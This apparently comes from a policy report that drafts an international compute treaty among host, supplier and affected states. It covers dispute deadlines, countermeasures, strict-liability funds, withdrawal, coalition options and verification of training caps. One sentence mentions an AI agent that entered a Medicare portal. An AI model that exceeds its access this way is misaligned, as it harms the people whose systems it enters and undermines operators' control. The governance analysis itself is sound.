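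The court held that neither the two breaches nor Hungary's notice of termination had ended the treaty. It told Hungary and Slovakia, which had inherited the project, to negotiate a way of running it together. Each owed the other compensation, and the judges suggested that both drop their claims. Negotiators drafted a settlement in 1998 that would have required another dam in Hungary, but a new Hungarian government refused it. Slovakia asked the court for a further judgment that year and withdrew the request in 2017. The treaty is still formally in force, Gabčíkovo produces electricity, and Hungary never built Nagymaros.

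### Limits on retaliation

The Danube judgment and articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001 give drafters a fairly clear test for countermeasures. An injured state must first call on the other to comply. Its response must be proportionate, aim to restore compliance rather than punish, and be as easy as possible to reverse. It may not use force, violate basic human rights or refuse to take part in an agreed dispute procedure. The Indus court applied similar conditions and found that India's decision to hold the treaty in abeyance was not a valid countermeasure, partly because it would disable the procedure for settling disputes.

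If D paid H a month late, H could therefore delay an optional upgrade, but it could not cut off D's hospitals. D has few countermeasures of its own, though it could withhold benefits such as tax relief for H's companies. S could do far more by delaying chip shipments to H, but lawyers disagree about whether a state may retaliate for an injury to another state. The treaty should settle this by letting S act at D's request after a ruling.

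### A ladder with deadlines

Dispute procedures for rivers are far too slow for a cluster. Under the UN Watercourses Convention, a state can demand impartial fact-finding only after six months of failed talks. If an arbitration about H's chips took 43 months, as the Kishenganga case did, many of the chips would be near the end of their useful life. The periods below are illustrative.

| Step | Evidence needed | Missed declaration | Hospital cut-off |
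|---|---|---|---|
| Technical clarification | Satellite image, meter reading or record of failed requests | 3 days | 1 hour |
| Fact-finding | Chip count, delivery records and operating logs | 12 days | 12 hours |
| Neutral expert | Network layout, or tests of what caused the failure | 21 days | 3 days |
| Arbitration | Proof of breach, of the state's responsibility and of any loss claimed | 60 days | 60 days |
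| Countermeasures | A ruling, a written demand and an estimate of the harm | 10 days after the ruling | 10 days after the ruling |
| Partial suspension | Proof that a serious breach has continued | After 6 months | After 6 months |

Injury is hard to prove without shared data, according to the JURIST commentary on the Nile. D would therefore need the operator's logs as well as its own hospitals' records to claim compensation.

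### A missed declaration

Suppose a satellite image shows a new building six kilometres from H's cluster, with enough cooling for about 60 MW of chips. D asks what it is. H replies within three days that the building holds 40,000 H100-class chips, below the trigger of 60,000, and so needs no declaration. If H had forgotten to declare a building that required it, H could correct the record and the matter would end there.

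Inspectors confirm the number of chips and find fast cables linking the site to the declared cluster of 100,000 chips. Under Article 1, chips that work on the same job count together, so the remaining question is whether the two sites are training one model. A neutral expert would examine the cables and traffic logs to find out. The parties would need arbitrators only if H accepted the expert's findings but denied that they amounted to a breach.

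The first four steps take up to 96 days. Working together, 140,000 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks, before the expert had reported. The head of the commission's technical staff can suspend the job for 72 hours under Article 9, and the other parties can add seven days, but the expert has 21 days to report. The treaty therefore needs an emergency arbitrator who can extend the pause until then. The Ratle order serves the same purpose, but a five-month delay is tolerable there only because pouring concrete takes a long time.

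If H still refused to declare the building, S could delay further chips for that building. Stopping supplies to the whole cluster would be disproportionate and could harm D's hospitals.

### A sudden cut-off

If D's hospitals lose service, their own records will prove it within minutes but won't show the cause. The operator's logs should show whether it was a fault, a commercial decision or an order from H. D would switch to its backup at once, whatever the cause.

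If a fault cut off the hospitals' service, the operator repairs it and there may be no dispute. If the operator cut the hospitals off to serve a customer who paid more, the technical staff can order it to restore the service while the parties argue. If the claimant had to prove the breach before getting a remedy, as is usual in law, patients would be left waiting.

An order from H on security grounds is harder to review. Article 9 does not let the staff reverse it, and H may be unwilling to show its intelligence to anyone. The arbitrators could let H choose between showing them the evidence in private and keeping it secret but compensating the hospitals as if the measure had been unjustified. If the hospitals lost $2 million a day, a 30-day cut-off would cost H $60 million, well above the $35 million that the reserved chips earn in a year. H could still act on a real threat, but a false claim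 of danger would be expensive. The money would not help a patient harmed on the first night, so D still needs the backup.

### When a private company's system does the harm

Most harm from a cluster would come from a company's system, and under the no-harm rule H pays only if its own lack of care contributed. The victim would have to sue the company, probably in a foreign court. Under strict liability, the victim must prove only that the company's activity caused the damage, while a fault-based system also requires proof that the company was careless.

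Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that fault is a poor test of liability for AI harm because victims cannot see how a system reached its decision, and several companies may have built, adapted and run it. Tran looks for alternatives in vaccine compensation, financial rescues and nuclear power. Covax, which supplied Covid-19 vaccines to poorer countries, had a no-fault compensation scheme that covered people even in conflict zones. That precedent does not justify using public money to compensate for AI harm, because AI is mostly a commercial business rather than a public emergency programme, and taxpayers would bear the losses while companies kept the profits.

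Tran's nuclear example is closer to a cluster, and the treaties on space objects and oil tankers offer two other designs.

| | Nuclear plants (Paris Convention) | Space objects | Oil tankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | The plant's operator | The launching state | The ship's owner |
| Must the victim prove fault? | No | Not for damage on the ground | No |
| Limit on the first payer | At least €700 million | None | Depends on the ship's size |
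| Further money | €500 million from the state, then €300 million from members jointly | None | An international fund paid for by oil importers |

Nuclear treaties direct every claim to the plant's operator, a rule called channelling. Victims know whom to sue, and the operator has to buy insurance. Tran notes that no nuclear convention excuses the operator from liability even for a terrorist attack, because the operator is responsible for guarding the plant. Under the same rule, a computing cluster's operator could be liable if a customer used its chips to attack D's banks.

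The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes the launching state pay for damage even if a private company launched the object. In 1978, a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. A similar rule would be the simplest arrangement for D, but H would be insuring every company on its territory without limit. The convention also covers only death, injury and damage to property, so it would be a poor model for stolen data or an interrupted service.

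The oil fund is the most useful for spreading the cost. It pays when the damage exceeds the shipowner's limit, when the owner has no money, and even when nobody can identify the ship, provided the oil came from a tanker. D would often be similarly unable to identify the source of an attack by an AI agent.

### A fund for clusters

A compute treaty could make the cluster's operator pay the first $200 million of damage from any incident and have a fund cover the next $800 million. If an agent caused losses of $600 million in D, the operator's insurer would pay $200 million and the fund $400 million. Divided among 20 clusters of 100,000 chips each, that $400 million would come to $200 a chip, the price of renting a chip for 100 hours. Operators could pay into the fund after an incident, as American nuclear operators do after a very large accident, so the fund would not need a large reserve.

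The operator is not always the company most at fault. OpenAI, for example, controlled the agent that entered the Medicare portal, but the chips may have belonged to someone else. Making the operator pay first still helps the victim, because the operator is named in a declaration and carries insurance. The operator could then recover the money from the developer or customer under their contract. Tran worries that strict liability may bankrupt small companies and slow innovation, and that channelling liability to one party lets a careless one escape. The risk to small companies is lower here because the treaty covers only large clusters, and the operator's right to recover the money makes it harder for a careless party to escape liability.

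Insurers have little experience with AI agents and may refuse to cover an attack that hits thousands of victims at once. The time limit for claims also has to match how long the evidence is kept. The Paris Convention generally allows ten years for damage to property, but operators under Article 6 keep logs for only two. D would need to notify a claim within those two years so that the operator preserved the relevant logs.

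The fund should not pay for deliberate cut-offs. A government that orders one should bear the cost, because otherwise operators elsewhere would be paying for its foreign policy.

### Leaving the treaty

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, as is the case with the Indus treaty, general treaty law usually lets a party leave only if the others agree or clearly intended to allow it. Few hosts would sign a compute treaty on those terms, because nobody knows what clusters will look like in ten years.

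A short exit period is also dangerous, because H could prepare a secret project while it was a member and leave as soon as the project was ready. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In 2003, it announced that it was withdrawing and claimed that it had to give only one more day's notice. It tested a bomb in 2006.

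A 12-month notice period for withdrawal is a reasonable compromise for H, S and D. If it were shorter, S could withdraw to avoid the 12 months' notice it owes before withholding chips. The ten years' notice in the Columbia River Treaty would span several generations of chips. All duties, including inspections, should continue during the notice period, because H's cluster could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time. D's hospitals may need longer to move, so their service should continue for 24 months from the date of notice.

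Scher and colleagues would require a state that leaves the treaty to surrender its clusters. That fits a ban on superintelligence, but a host that had promised only warning and access would not accept it. H should keep the chips it bought. Chips that D owns jointly should remain D's property, and H should either let D remove them or pay their market value. S could also make location checks a condition of each sale, so that they continue after H leaves. Some nuclear supply agreements similarly attach inspections to the material itself.

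The commission should delete H's raw inspection data once it has settled any open claims. Otherwise, states that no longer have treaty ties with H would still hold its secrets. The hospitals can already retrieve their records under Article 5, and they should keep any emergency copy of the model until they have a replacement.

### Model wording

These illustrative articles continue the draft, and the figures in square brackets are for negotiation.

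> Article 12: Disputes
>
> 1. A Party shall answer a question about a suspected breach within [3] days, or within [1] hour if a registered service has stopped. If the answer does not settle the matter, the technical staff shall report on the facts within a further [12] days or [12] hours respectively.
>
> 2. A neutral expert from a standing list shall decide any remaining technical question within [21] days, or within [3] days if a registered service has stopped. The decision binds the Parties and any arbitrators.
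>
> 3. Any Party to the dispute may take other questions to three arbitrators, who shall decide within [60] days even if a Party refuses to take part. Their chair shall decide within [3] days whether a question belongs to them or to the expert.
>
> 4. An emergency arbitrator may order temporary measures within [48] hours, but may not reverse a measure under Article 5(3). A Party that will not show the arbitrators its evidence for such a measure shall compensate the users of any registered service that it interrupts.
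>
> Article 13: Countermeasures and suspension
>
> 1. If a Party does not comply with a ruling within [10] days of a written demand, the injured Party may suspend duties it owes that Party, in proportion to the harm. A supplier Party may do the same at the injured Party's request.
>
> 2. If a serious breach continues for [6] months after a ruling, the other Parties may unanimously suspend the rights of the Party in breach.
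>
> 3. No Party may suspend a registered service, inspections, emergency notices or the procedure in Article 12 on these grounds, or suspend any duty because of a dispute on another subject.
>
> Article 14: Compensation
>
> 1. An operator shall compensate victims in other Parties for damage caused by an AI system running on its cluster, without proof of fault, up to [$200 million] for each incident, and shall insure itself for that amount. Damage includes lost data, interrupted services and direct financial loss.
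>
> 2. A fund shall cover further damage up to a total of [$1 billion], and shall cover all damage up to that total if the operator cannot pay or nobody can identify the cluster. Operators shall finance the fund in proportion to their declared chips.
>
> 3. An operator that knowingly permits the harm or fails to keep the required records loses the limit on its liability. The host Party shall pay for any remaining damage that its own lack of care caused.
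>
> Article 15: Withdrawal
>
> 1. A Party may withdraw with [12] months' notice and written reasons. Its duties continue during that period.
>
> 2. The Parties shall maintain registered services, and the supply of parts for them, for [24] months from the date of notice.
>
> 3. Withdrawal does not affect joint property or claims about earlier events. The commission shall delete the withdrawing Party's raw inspection data within [90] days of settling the last claim.

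### Great powers and courts

H or S may be a great power, and no court can force a great power to comply. The United States withdrew from the Nicaragua case before the 1986 judgment and then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Small states have struggled to enforce rulings even when they had permission to retaliate. In 2007, World Trade Organization arbitrators allowed Antigua to suspend $21 million a year of protection for American intellectual property, after the United States failed to comply with a ruling on online gambling. More than 15 years later, Antigua had not used that right.

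Supporters of courts can reply that a ruling changes what other states and companies do. If arbitrators found against H, the commission would stop releasing D's deposits, S could lawfully delay chips, and H might lose other customers. A scholar quoted by Khan thinks the Indus award carries diplomatic weight even though India rejects it. India also has reason to want upstream states to keep their word, because it lies downstream of China on the Brahmaputra. JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* suggests that India's conduct on the Indus could become a precedent for other shared rivers.

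A dispute between the United States and Mexico is better evidence that a powerful state may give way without a court. In the 1960s, an American irrigation project made the Colorado River so salty that it damaged Mexican crops. The two countries' 1944 treaty guaranteed Mexico a quantity of water but did not clearly set its quality. After 12 years of protests and talks, the United States accepted a limit on salt in 1973. It had reason to cooperate because Mexico controls tributaries of the Rio Grande. In 2020, Mexico owed the United States more than 300,000 acre-feet of water from those tributaries and sent its National Guard to retake a dam from farmers who had shut the valves. Criddle and Fox-Decent report that a protester died in the clashes. Mexico has since fallen further behind on the water it owes.

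Each of those countries could withhold water from the other, but D has nothing similar to withhold from H. A ruling would therefore protect D mainly through how S, the insurers and H's other customers responded to it. If H and S were the same great power, D would lose the strongest of these protections and have to rely on its backup and on that state's interest in keeping its customers.

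## Choosing the parties and the first commitments

The draft articles so far assume that H, S and D are all willing to sign. Among real states, the United States is both the largest host and the main supplier, China is the second-largest host, and most others are closer to D's position. Drafters could begin with an agreement between the United States and China alone, a club of host and supplier states, or an open treaty in which affected states also vote. The choice of parties limits which commitments can come first, because a government that will share data may still refuse inspectors or a cap on its training runs.

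### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as recorded in the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the talks as part of stabilising the whole relationship, whereas the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence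 Governance* (2025) recommended building on this agreement with official talks about other military uses of AI.

The official AI talks then lapsed for two years, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds remarkable. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart them, and in September set up a regular dialogue and the incident channel. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the dialogue is for exchanging "views on risks and benefits", which commits neither side to anything. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

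The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group. Trump told the leaders there that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). He had taken the same position at the UN General Assembly in September. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate more closely, to prevent security risks from AI and to keep it under human control, according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*. A day later, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

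HotNews.ro's summary of the Chinese account includes Xi's appeal but no agreement on military decisions. The two governments appear not to have published a joint text, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither had explained how the understanding would work. They issued a joint declaration with Russia in Shenzhen, but the points reported in The Daily Jagran's *We Spy On Each Other* (2026) concern UN reform, energy, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. Each government has therefore confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel in its own words, but the rule on military decisions depends on Bessent's description.

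Trump objects to global rules but not to every agreement with China. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that on 20 November he said the two countries could work together on safeguards and called them the only leading players in AI. Cui Fan, an economist quoted in the article, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Trump could sign a bilateral agreement without contradicting himself, but hardly a treaty open to other states.

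### An agreement between the two largest hosts

A bilateral agreement would cover most of the world's large clusters. Epoch AI estimates that the two countries together have about 82% of the AI compute installed since 2022. The two governments could also bind their own companies abroad, which would extend the agreement to many American-run sites in other countries.

Either government could block the treaty. In the US, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators could also block it if all 100 voted. A president can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement instead, but a successor could easily withdraw from the agreement.

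China has its own reason to want warnings. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Anthropic's limited release of Mythos changed the debate in Beijing. Officials first suspected hype, then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. China is in D's position in this respect, although it has far more ways to respond.

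An agreement between these two would leave out D, and also H if H is a third country. If the world has about 20 million AI chips, and the chips that supply the 18% of compute outside the two countries are of average performance, there are about 3.6 million of them, enough for 36 clusters the size of H's. A developer that wanted to avoid giving notice could look for capacity there. War on the Rocks accepts that a real agreement would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services. The agreement would also leave out Taiwan, the home of TSMC, which makes almost all advanced AI chips. Feifei Hung, another contributor to DigiChina, points out that Taiwan's future increasingly depends on negotiations it takes no part in.

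### A club of hosts and suppliers

Members of an AI club could influence clusters in third countries by refusing to sell chips to any cluster whose host had not accepted declarations and inspections. The 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which seven states founded after India's 1974 nuclear test, similarly apply common conditions to their nuclear exports. Controlling chip sales would cover nearly all new frontier clusters outside China, but the club would have less influence over the use of installed chips until they needed replacing.

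If the club decided by consensus, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does, any member could block a decision. China has used that power since 2016 to keep India out of that group. Majority voting would help only partly, because the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan each control a step of chip production that nobody else can yet replace, and any of them could frustrate a decision by not carrying it out. Taiwan's membership would also be a problem because most governments do not recognise it as a state. The World Trade Organization solved this by admitting Taiwan as a separate customs territory, and the club could do the same.

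Pax Silica is the nearest thing to such a club, but it excludes China and guarantees nobody a supply of chips. American policy towards hosts is also unsettled. According to Global Times, Trump said on 20 November that his administration would not let American companies build data centres overseas. That is hard to reconcile with the Gulf deals, or with the export rule issued four days earlier, which makes it easier for American companies to operate abroad. A state considering becoming a host cannot tell which policy will last.

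D would have no vote in such a club. It might share the members' interest in preventing attacks, but the members sell the services D buys and could agree on terms that suit sellers.

### An open treaty

An open treaty would give D a vote, but it would cover only the clusters in states that joined. Without the United States and China, it would cover at most 18% of the world's compute. If a conference adopted the text by majority, no single state could block it, but the large hosts could ignore it. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. The UN Watercourses Convention took 17 years to enter into force, although it needed only 35 ratifications.

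| Starting point | Clusters covered | Who could block it | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | About 82% of compute, plus some sites their companies run abroad | Either government, or a third of the US Senate | Other hosts, Taiwan and all affected states |
| Club of hosts and suppliers | Nearly all new clusters outside China; Chinese ones only if China joins | Any member under consensus; in practice, each key supplier | Affected states, and probably China |
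| Open treaty | Only those in states that join | Nobody can block the text, but large hosts can make it ineffective | Any host that prefers to stay out |

### What other states want

Many governments judge AI agreements first by whether they widen access. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), India and much of the Global South ask who can use frontier models and under what conditions, while the major powers are beginning to agree on catastrophic risks. In July 2024, China proposed a General Assembly resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, that called for help with skills and infrastructure rather than limits on development. The Daily Jagran (2026) reports that India would rather have flexible rules that each country can adapt than strict uniform ones. Carney told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Canada was working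 with other democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers".

Xi has made more concrete offers to developing countries than Trump has. He promised to help them develop their own AI, and at the BRICS summit in New Delhi he proposed a shared cloud platform and an open-source community. These offers could reduce D's dependence on American companies, but a Chinese-run cloud would make D dependent on its Chinese operator instead.

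Stauffacher tries to combine the two sets of demands. He follows the approach governments took after the 2008 financial crisis, when they agreed on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left other banks to national regulators. His binding treaty would cover only the gravest risks, such as loss of control over a frontier system, and only models that took 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP to train and were much more capable than earlier ones. Governments would cooperate voluntarily on testing and incident reports, and decide everything else for themselves. He pairs these limits with wider access to attract countries outside the major AI governance initiatives. He cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of these initiatives in 2024.

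H's cluster could train a model in that range within 90 days. But its next model would probably not be far beyond the state of the art, so the binding rules would not apply. Even if they did, they would not protect D's hospitals from a cut-off. D would benefit more from the access half of the bargain, for example from open models it could adapt and run on a regional cluster. Stauffacher warns that many developing countries think the nuclear powers never delivered the peaceful technology they promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. D should therefore ask for access when the treaty takes effect, instead of a promise to negotiate it later.

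The UN could host these negotiations and supply agreed facts, but it cannot impose the result. The General Assembly resolution that created the AI panel and the Global Dialogue limits both to non-military matters and requires the panel's reports to be "non-prescriptive". Only the Security Council could bind every state, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

### Making promises that the other side can check

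*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States and China will keep an agreement more readily if each can see that the other is keeping it. The paper, written for the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings together Chinese and Western researchers, draws lessons from past cooperation and asks how governments can turn broad aims into concrete claims that someone can check. Xi's appeal to keep AI under human control is too broad to verify, but inspectors could at least test the claim that no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP began without notice.

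The paper discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The draft treaty in this report has a possible example of each: an inspector's visit is oversight, re-running part of a training run helps to prove what happened, and slow connections between groups of chips are a limit built into the infrastructure. Shih and colleagues also want research on verification tools that both countries trust. This would help because China is unlikely to accept measurements from a device that only American engineers have examined.

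The paper is meant to prepare for dialogue. Shih and colleagues admit that some methods are more mature than others, and that workable arrangements need more research, testing and talks with governments and companies. This limit is significant because a method that experts on both sides trust may still fail if a company refuses to install it or an intelligence agency objects.

American and Chinese weapons laboratories tried something similar in the 1990s, when they worked together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material. They demonstrated the equipment in Beijing in 1998. The exchange ended after a US congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. A spying scandal could end technical cooperation on AI in the same way, since AI laboratories are at least as likely to be targets.

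Financial auditing is a more encouraging case. For years, China would not let American inspectors see the audit files of Chinese companies listed in New York. A 2020 US law threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges, and in August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement. More than 30 American inspectors then spent nine weeks examining files in Hong Kong, and in December the US audit regulator announced it had received complete access. The subject was narrow, the inspectors knew exactly which files they needed, and refusing access risked getting the companies delisted. But only the Americans carried out inspections, and an audit file is much less sensitive than the code of a frontier model.

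### Warning or a cap

The least demanding bargain would require each side to declare large training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them, but would still allow them. War on the Rocks considers this weaker than a cap but still useful, because a government that knows what its rival is training has less need for an expensive emergency programme of its own. The draft by Scher and colleagues would instead stop the runs. Staff at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, do not go as far, but they argue that research on controlling AI needs time above all, and that the two presidents could help provide it.

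A government that expects to keep its lead has little reason to give even a warning. In September, Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News. Detailed declarations are therefore unlikely soon, although his Treasury Secretary proposed the incident channel.

A cap would protect other states better than a warning agreement if it worked, because a warning does not stop a dangerous model. But an undetected breach would be more damaging under a cap. Both sides keep training under a warning agreement, so a secret run might put one of them a few months ahead. With a cap, the side that complies stays at the limit while the other's lead grows. If a cheating state kept doubling its largest cluster every seven months, the cluster would be more than three times as large after a year.

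A cap therefore requires inspectors to account for far more of the world's chips. At the speed assumed earlier, one H100-class chip performs about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Dividing a cap by this figure gives the number of hidden chips that could break it within a year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and the last column shows how quickly that many could break each cap.

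| Cap on a training run | Hidden chips that could break it in a year | Time for a million chips to break it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 80 | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 8,000 | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 80,000 | 29 days |

Nobody is likely to gather all those million chips in one secret place, so the middle column is more useful. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, so a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is close to what outsiders could monitor now. They are not close to being able to monitor a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, because the 8,000 chips needed to reach it draw only about 12 MW. The cap would also have to fall as algorithms improve, which would make secret sites even harder to find.

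### A sequence of commitments

The parties could start by exchanging data, which requires no foreign access to a cluster, but they need common definitions first. Before the September talks, the analyst Paul Triolo expected the US and Chinese governments to begin with questions such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. They could then agree on a form for incident reports, test the contact points and exchange declarations of their largest clusters. The Carnegie Endowment suggests limited sharing of information about new threats and ways to test for dangerous capabilities, so that each country becomes safer on its own territory. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with specialist subgroups, introduced in phases and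 including people from industry.

Inspections should begin once the data are good enough to check. A reasonable test is whether the number of chips a host declares matches the delivery records to within 2% for two quarters in a row. If S's companies have delivered 100,000 chips to H, no more than 2,000 could be missing from H's declarations without an explanation. But a host could fail this test on purpose to keep inspectors out, so inspections should start after 18 months even if the numbers still do not match. A trial visit before then would let both sides practise protecting secrets.

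A cap should come last, and only if three conditions hold. Inspectors must have had access for at least a year without an unexplained refusal. Every state with enough chips to break the cap must have joined. The unaccounted-for chips must be too few to break it within, say, a year. The third condition would allow a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP well before one of 10²⁶.

AI may advance faster than this sequence allows. Scher and colleagues would accept adoption in stages but regard delay as dangerous, and they are right if their view of the risk is correct. Yet demanding inspections at the outset could leave the parties with no agreement, as it did on underground nuclear tests in 1963. An emergency clause would let them move faster after a serious incident, when governments may accept measures they had refused shortly before.

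D's hospitals should not have to wait for any of these steps, because continued service depends on contracts, a register and money, and D can confirm it from its own records. Two agreements would therefore work best. In the first, the United States and China would warn each other about frontier training, since no one else can do it for them. In the second, a willing host, such as a middle power, would sign the treaty with its customers on notice and access, and S and other states could join later.

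Under draft Article 16, the treaty enters into force when at least one host state and one affected state have ratified it, and a supplier state's duties begin when it joins. Any state may become an observer by written notice. Observers must receive emergency notices under Article 4 and may send the technical staff evidence of harm. Draft Article 17 introduces the commitments in stages. Inspections under Article 7 apply to a host party once its declarations have matched delivery records to within [2]% for two successive quarters, or [18] months after it joins, whichever comes first. Each host party must accept one trial inspection before then. The parties may cap training runs through a separate protocol that binds only those that ratify it. The protocol may take effect only after [12] months of inspections, and only if the technical staff find that unaccounted chips could not break the cap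 within [12] months. After a serious AI incident, the parties must meet within [7] days to decide whether to begin a later stage early. Delay or failure at any stage does not affect registered services.

H and D could bring this treaty into force without S. Until S joins, D should put part of what it saves on the weaker guarantee towards a second operator. S may be more willing to join a treaty that already works than to negotiate one from the beginning. But it may also decide to remain an observer and receive the notices without promising anything, so H and D should reserve the detailed declarations for full parties.
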